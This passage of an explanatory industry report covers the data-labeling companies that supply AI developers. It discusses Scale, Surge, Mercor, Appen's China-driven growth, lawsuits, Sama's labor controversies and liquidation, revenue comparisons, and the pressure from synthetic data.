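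Forbes reported manipulated bonus payments and suspected North Korean workers among Mercor's contractors. According to Sacra, Mercor said it had recovered the fraudulent payments and that customers lost no money. Scale separately sued Mercor, alleging that Mercor had taken confidential documents about customer strategy. Scale later dropped the case and cannot bring the same claims again.

Two of Surge's documents leaked in July 2025. One, which Surge had made public by mistake, contained guidelines for training chatbots on subjects such as medical advice and violence. The other listed the websites workers should use or avoid when training Anthropic's Claude.

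Surge also faces a proposed class action, filed in San Francisco in May 2025. The plaintiffs say the company wrongly treated full-time workers as independent contractors and owes them millions in unpaid wages. Surge calls the suit "without merit", according to Contrary Research. No ruling or settlement was public by November 2026. *Feeding the machine* reported that Scale also faces a California lawsuit alleging wage theft.

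If Surge lost and had to reclassify its workers as employees, payroll taxes and benefits would use up much of what it saves by relying on a crowd.

### Comparing the revenue figures

These companies are privately held, so unlike Appen, they do not have to publish audited accounts. Most available figures are leaks, executives' statements or estimates, and they measure different things.

Reuters reported that Scale's revenue for 2024 was US$870 million. Sacra's *Scale AI* gives US$950 million, but this is probably a run-rate, because the 25% growth it reports matches the increase from its 2023 run-rate of US$760 million. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates a run-rate of US$1.5 billion at the end of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure. Reuters' figure is the best one to compare with Appen's annual revenue.

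Surge's US$1.2 billion revenue figure is also uncertain. Contrary Research says Surge reported it, while Sacra's *Surge AI* presents it as an estimate of annualized revenue. Reuters' sources put annual revenue above US$1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so the rough size is credible. Surge has not published a more recent figure.

Mercor's gross revenue was US$614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% came from companies that develop AI models, according to financial documents that The Information obtained for *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Doubling the half-year figure gives US$1.23 billion, well below the US$2 billion run-rate that Foody announced for June, because sales were rising quickly.

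"Gross" means before Mercor pays its contractors, who receive 60–70% of the money. Mercor therefore kept roughly US$184–246 million of the US$614 million. In TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, Foody defended the method as common accounting practice. Appen also reports revenue before paying its crowd, and it kept about 36% in 2023, so Mercor's gross revenue can fairly be compared with Appen's. Comparing it with the revenue of a software company that has no crowd to pay would be misleading.

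| Company | Revenue (US$) | Kind of figure | Valuation (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 870 million, 2024 | Full year, press report | 29 billion, June 2025 |
| Surge | 1.2 billion, 2024 | Unaudited, possibly a run-rate | 24 billion, Forbes estimate, September 2025 |
| Mercor | 614 million, first half of 2026 | Gross, company documents | 20 billion, November 2026 |
| Mercor | 3 billion, October 2026 | Gross run-rate, estimated by Sacra | |
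| Handshake, AI training only | Nearly 1 billion, 2026 | Gross run-rate, reported by The Information | 3.5 billion, January 2022 |
| micro1 | 500 million, August 2026 | Gross run-rate | 500 million, September 2025 |
| Turing | About 300 million | Run-rate | 2.2 billion, March 2025 |

The valuations are also hard to compare. Handshake's dates from before it sold any training data. Surge held talks with investors in 2025 at a valuation of up to US$30 billion, but had not announced a completed share sale by August 2026. Mercor's valuation comes from a US$750 million raise it announced on 10 November 2026. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that some of that money bought shares from employees and that Mercor has not disclosed how much was left for the company.

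## The older companies and the shape of the market, 2025 to 2026

Appen's revenue rose 17% to US$119.9 million in the first half of 2026, and all of the growth came from Appen China, the segment that also serves Japan and Korea. Appen China's revenue rose 80% to US$76.2 million, about 64% of the company's total, according to Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026). Revenue from the rest of the world, which the company reports as Appen Global, fell 27% to US$43.7 million. KPMG reviewed the half-year accounts but did not audit them.

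### Appen's growth in China

The same split was already visible in 2025, although the headline growth figure partly obscured it. Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) reported that revenue grew 4.5%, to US$230.8 million, but that comparison excludes the US$13.4 million Google paid in early 2024 before its contract ended. With Google included, revenue fell 1.5%, from US$234.3 million.

Excluding Google is a fair way to judge the remaining business. On that basis, Appen China's revenue rose by US$44.0 million in 2025, but Appen Global's fell by US$34.1 million, or 21%. With Google's 2024 payments included, Appen Global's revenue fell by 27%.

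Appen Global's revenue also swings sharply from one quarter to the next:

| Quarter | Appen Global (US$ million) | Appen China (US$ million) | Total (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 41.4 | 32.1 | 73.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19.9 | 34.9 | 54.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 23.8 | 41.3 | 65.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | | | 73.9 |

Much of the strong finish to 2025 came from new generative AI work, including one project worth more than US$10 million that grew faster than Appen had expected. Appen Global's revenue then halved in a single quarter, which Appen attributed to the usual seasonal pattern and the nature of project work.

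Appen published its third-quarter report on 29 October 2026, according to InvestSMART's list of company announcements, *Appen Limited (ASX: APX)*. Quartr's *Appen Q3 2026 TU earnings summary* reports that third-quarter revenue rose 34% from a year earlier and gross margin reached 43.3%. The summary is AI-generated, but its nine-month revenue of US$193.8 million agrees with the half-year accounts. It does not split third-quarter revenue by segment, so the increase could reflect a recovery at Appen Global, further growth in China or both.

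Appen kept its 2026 revenue forecast of US$270–300 million but now expects to finish in the lower half of that range. To do so, it needs fourth-quarter revenue of US$76–91 million, 4–24% more than a year earlier. It expects underlying EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, with some one-off costs removed) to be in the upper half of its forecast range of about 5–10% of revenue.

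Appen's shares stood at A$1.275 when the report came out and later fell to A$1.04. That price valued the company at A$279 million, about 5% of its peak value in 2020.

### What Appen China's success shows

Appen sells training data to developers of large language models through Appen China, a segment whose annualized revenue passed US$100 million in June 2025 and US$175 million a year later. Appen attributes this growth to generative AI projects, including work for Chinese technology companies that are expanding abroad and need data in other languages. Chief executive Ryan Kolln told shareholders that Appen China was much larger than its leading listed local competitor, which Appen's *2026 Annual General Meeting* (2026) identifies as Data Ocean. That comparison leaves out private labeling companies and the work that Chinese developers do themselves.

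Generative AI is also a smaller part of the business than Appen's account of its growth suggests. Appen says generative AI made up 29.0% of company-wide revenue in the first half of 2026, or about US$35 million. Even if all of that came from Appen China, more than half of Appen China's revenue came from other work.

Appen also cannot easily repeat this success in America. Appen China has its own operations, technology and customers, so a strong reputation with a model developer in Beijing may matter little to one in San Francisco. Appen China's gross margins are traditionally lower than Appen Global's, but it keeps its other costs low enough to make money. Its underlying EBITDA was US$12.1 million in the first half of 2026, or 15.9% of revenue, while Appen Global lost US$4.5 million. Sales of prebuilt datasets helped, because Appen can sell the same recordings or images to several customers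 without paying people to make them again.

Kolln presents working for both American and Chinese developers as an advantage, since Appen can grow whichever side is spending. Alexandr Wang's criticism of companies with a customer mix like Surge's suggests it could also become a political problem. Appen lists governments among its customers, but does not say in its 2026 results that it has lost any American work because of its Chinese business.

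Appen Global is trying to win the kind of work that went to Surge and Mercor. In 2026 it has checked a coding model's output for security flaws, labeled first-person video for training robots and built reinforcement learning environments covering 20 subject areas. Its revenue from customers other than the largest rose 65% from the first quarter to the second, but from a small base, and the increase did not make up for the decline in older work.

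Appen Global is also cutting costs by using AI in its operations. It plans to save about US$12 million a year, with roughly 70% of the cuts in place by the end of 2026. Savings at that rate would have more than covered its first-half loss.

### TELUS Digital, TaskUs and Mechanical Turk

TELUS International, which bought Lionbridge AI and nearly bought Appen, also struggled. It renamed itself TELUS Digital in 2024. It had gone public at US$25 a share in early 2021, and in October 2025 its parent, TELUS, bought out the other shareholders for US$4.50 a share. Most of its revenue came from customer service and technology outsourcing, so the fall in its share price is weak evidence of how the labeling business performed.

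TaskUs nearly left the stock market too. In May 2025 its founders and the investment firm Blackstone, which already controlled the company together, agreed to buy the remaining shares for US$16.50 each. The deal needed approval from the holders of a majority of those shares but did not get it, and the two sides ended the agreement in October.

TaskUs was in a better position than Appen because it did not rely on labeling, so a drop in labeling orders would do it less damage. Its revenue was US$995 million in 2024, mostly from customer support and content moderation, and its AI services grew faster than its support business in 2025. Its office staff could also move between these kinds of work, at least where the skills were similar.

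Amazon Mechanical Turk, the open marketplace where Figure Eight's founders ran their first experiments, launched in 2005 and reportedly closed in 2026. Buyers had to do most of the checking themselves. Chatbots made this harder, because workers could submit a chatbot's answer as their own. Chatbots also gave buyers a reason to skip the marketplace and ask a chatbot directly.

### The end of Sama

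Sama's managed workforce in East Africa was supposed to offer better jobs than an anonymous crowd. In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had hired Sama in late 2021 to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI needed the labels to build a filter to detect such text. Workers in Kenya took home between US$1.32 and US$2 an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay Sama US$12.50 an hour.

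Workers told TIME that the material had disturbed them and that the counseling was inadequate. Sama disputed this, saying that workers had access to counselors and could earn more than TIME reported, and that the US$12.50 also had to cover offices, managers and other costs. Take-home pay leaves out taxes and benefits, so the gap between the two rates was not all profit. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

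Sama also moderated Facebook posts for Meta in Nairobi, and this work led to two lawsuits. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued both companies in May 2022. He alleged that Sama had misled recruits about the job, exposed them to traumatic material without proper support and fired him for trying to organize a union. Sama denied mistreating its workers. Meta argued that it had not employed Motaung and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it.

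Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop content moderation and concentrate on labeling. More than 180 moderators then sued Sama, Meta and Majorel, the company that took over the Facebook work. They said Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel had refused to hire them because they had worked for Sama. Sama said it had followed Kenyan law. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction and that both cases against Meta could go ahead. It did not decide whether the workers' claims were true.

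Meta remained a customer after the moderation work ended. Sama announced 1,108 layoffs when Meta left in April 2026. TIME reported on 9 November 2026 that Sama was going into liquidation. Unlike a crowd platform, Sama still had employees and offices to pay for after its customer left.

### A few buyers and many suppliers

Data-labeling companies normally depend on a few customers, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. This dependence hurt Appen and Sama. Appen's five largest customers still supplied 67.9% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 88.9% in 2020. Mercor also gets nearly all of its revenue from AI developers.

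The buyers depend much less on any one supplier. OpenAI has bought from Scale, Surge, Turing and Mercor, and Meta has bought from Scale, Surge and Mercor. A lab can give similar work to two vendors, compare the results and send the next order to the better one. Using several vendors also limits how much each learns about the lab's plans. The Information describes labeling companies as important to AI developers but not absolutely crucial, and notes that customers have cut their spending at times.

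Signing a large customer does not guarantee a steady flow of work. Most of Appen Global's revenue comes from separate projects, and the customer decides how much data it needs during each one. A lab may stop a project because the new data no longer improves its model or because its researchers have moved on to another problem. Projects can also grow suddenly, and new ones can start at short notice, which is why Appen kept the top of its 2026 forecast at US$300 million even though it expected less.

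Contractors can also work for more than one company. A programmer can register with DataAnnotation, Outlier and Mercor and work for whichever has a project that week, so adding up the companies' advertised contractor numbers would count many people more than once. A vendor that wants to keep scarce experts has to offer better pay or steadier work than its rivals. The overlap also makes it harder for a lab to compare two vendors, since some of the same people may have worked on both vendors' data.

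### Where the money goes

Appen's accounts show how little room this leaves for a bad quarter. Its gross margin was 36.7% in the first half of 2026, so about US$63 of every US$100 in revenue went to the people doing the work. That does not all go to crowd contractors:

| Share of each US$100 in revenue, first half of 2026 | US$ |
|---|---|
| Crowd services | 45 |
| Employees working directly on projects | 18 |
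| Other employees | 22 |
| Information technology | 5 |
| Other running costs | 6 |
| Left before depreciation, exchange losses, interest and tax | 4 |

Depreciation and amortization came to another US$7, more than the US$4 that was left. Appen reported a net loss of US$4.5 million for the half.

If Appen's revenue had been 10% lower at the same gross margin, it would have lost about US$3.70 of gross profit for every US$100 of its original revenue. Without cuts to other costs, its underlying EBITDA would have fallen by more than four-fifths. Revenue growth has the opposite effect, which helps explain why underlying EBITDA rose to US$10.3 million in the third quarter.

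Appen is also relying more on its own employees, though it may still describe itself as having a crowd of more than a million. Its spending on project employees rose 66% from a year earlier, to US$21.6 million, while its spending on crowd services rose only 6%. The accounts do not divide these costs by segment, but the growth of Appen China is a likely reason.

Vendors of expert data do not necessarily keep a larger share of their revenue, since Mercor keeps about the same share of its gross revenue as Appen does. But a fast-growing company can spread its office and software costs over far more work.

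### Pressure from synthetic data and automatic grading

AI developers can also replace some human work with synthetic data, examples produced by a model. Kolln told Appen's shareholders that models trained this way can perform poorly in new situations. He also warned of model collapse, in which quality declines as each generation of models learns from the output of the last. This is a real danger when developers train repeatedly on unfiltered output, but they can reduce it by keeping human data in the training set and discarding bad examples.

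Synthetic data works best where software can recognize a correct answer. A developer can have a model write a hundred versions of a program, test each one and train only on those that pass. Nobody has to write or label the programs, though someone may have to write the tests. Legal advice is harder to check automatically, and experts still have to write rubrics for it. In both cases people do less repetitive work and spend more of their time deciding what counts as a good answer.

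Appen itself sells this kind of mixture, despite Kolln's warning. For one project in 2026, a model generated 1,000 documents and other items, and experts corrected invented facts, duplicates and structural errors before Appen delivered them.

Radha Basu of the Indian labeling company iMerit expects workers to move from routine annotation into testing models, red-teaming and oversight (Ananthu C U, 2026, *iMerit’s Radha Basu on how AI is reshaping India’s data annotation jobs*). iMerit sells those services, so it has an interest in this forecast. The change may leave out many current labelers. Someone who can outline cars accurately in photographs may not be able to judge a model's medical advice, and a company moving into expert work may prefer to hire a doctor.

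The revenue figures in the table below cover different periods and, for TELUS Digital and TaskUs, include large businesses other than data labeling.

| Company | Workforce model | Main work | Ownership | Revenue (US$) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appen | Crowd, with some project employees | Search relevance, speech and LLM data | Listed in Australia | 193.8 million, first nine months of 2026, unaudited | Growing in China; Appen Global shrank in the first half of 2026 |
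| Scale | Crowd and experts | LLM data and AI applications | Meta owns 49%, without votes | 870 million, 2024, press report | Moving towards applications |
| Surge | Crowd and experts | LLM data and reinforcement learning environments | Private | 1.2 billion, 2024, unaudited, possibly a run-rate | Operating |
| Mercor | Expert contractors | Expert data and evaluation | Private, with outside investors | 614 million gross, first half of 2026, company documents | Growing quickly |
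| TELUS Digital | Offices and crowd | Customer service, technology outsourcing and data labeling | Owned by TELUS | 2.66 billion, 2024, audited | Left the stock market in October 2025 |
| TaskUs | Mainly offices | Customer support, moderation and AI services | Listed in the US; Blackstone and the founders have control | 995 million, 2024, audited | Stayed listed after the 2025 buyout failed |
| Sama | Offices | Image, video and text labeling | Private | Not published | Liquidation reported in November 2026 |
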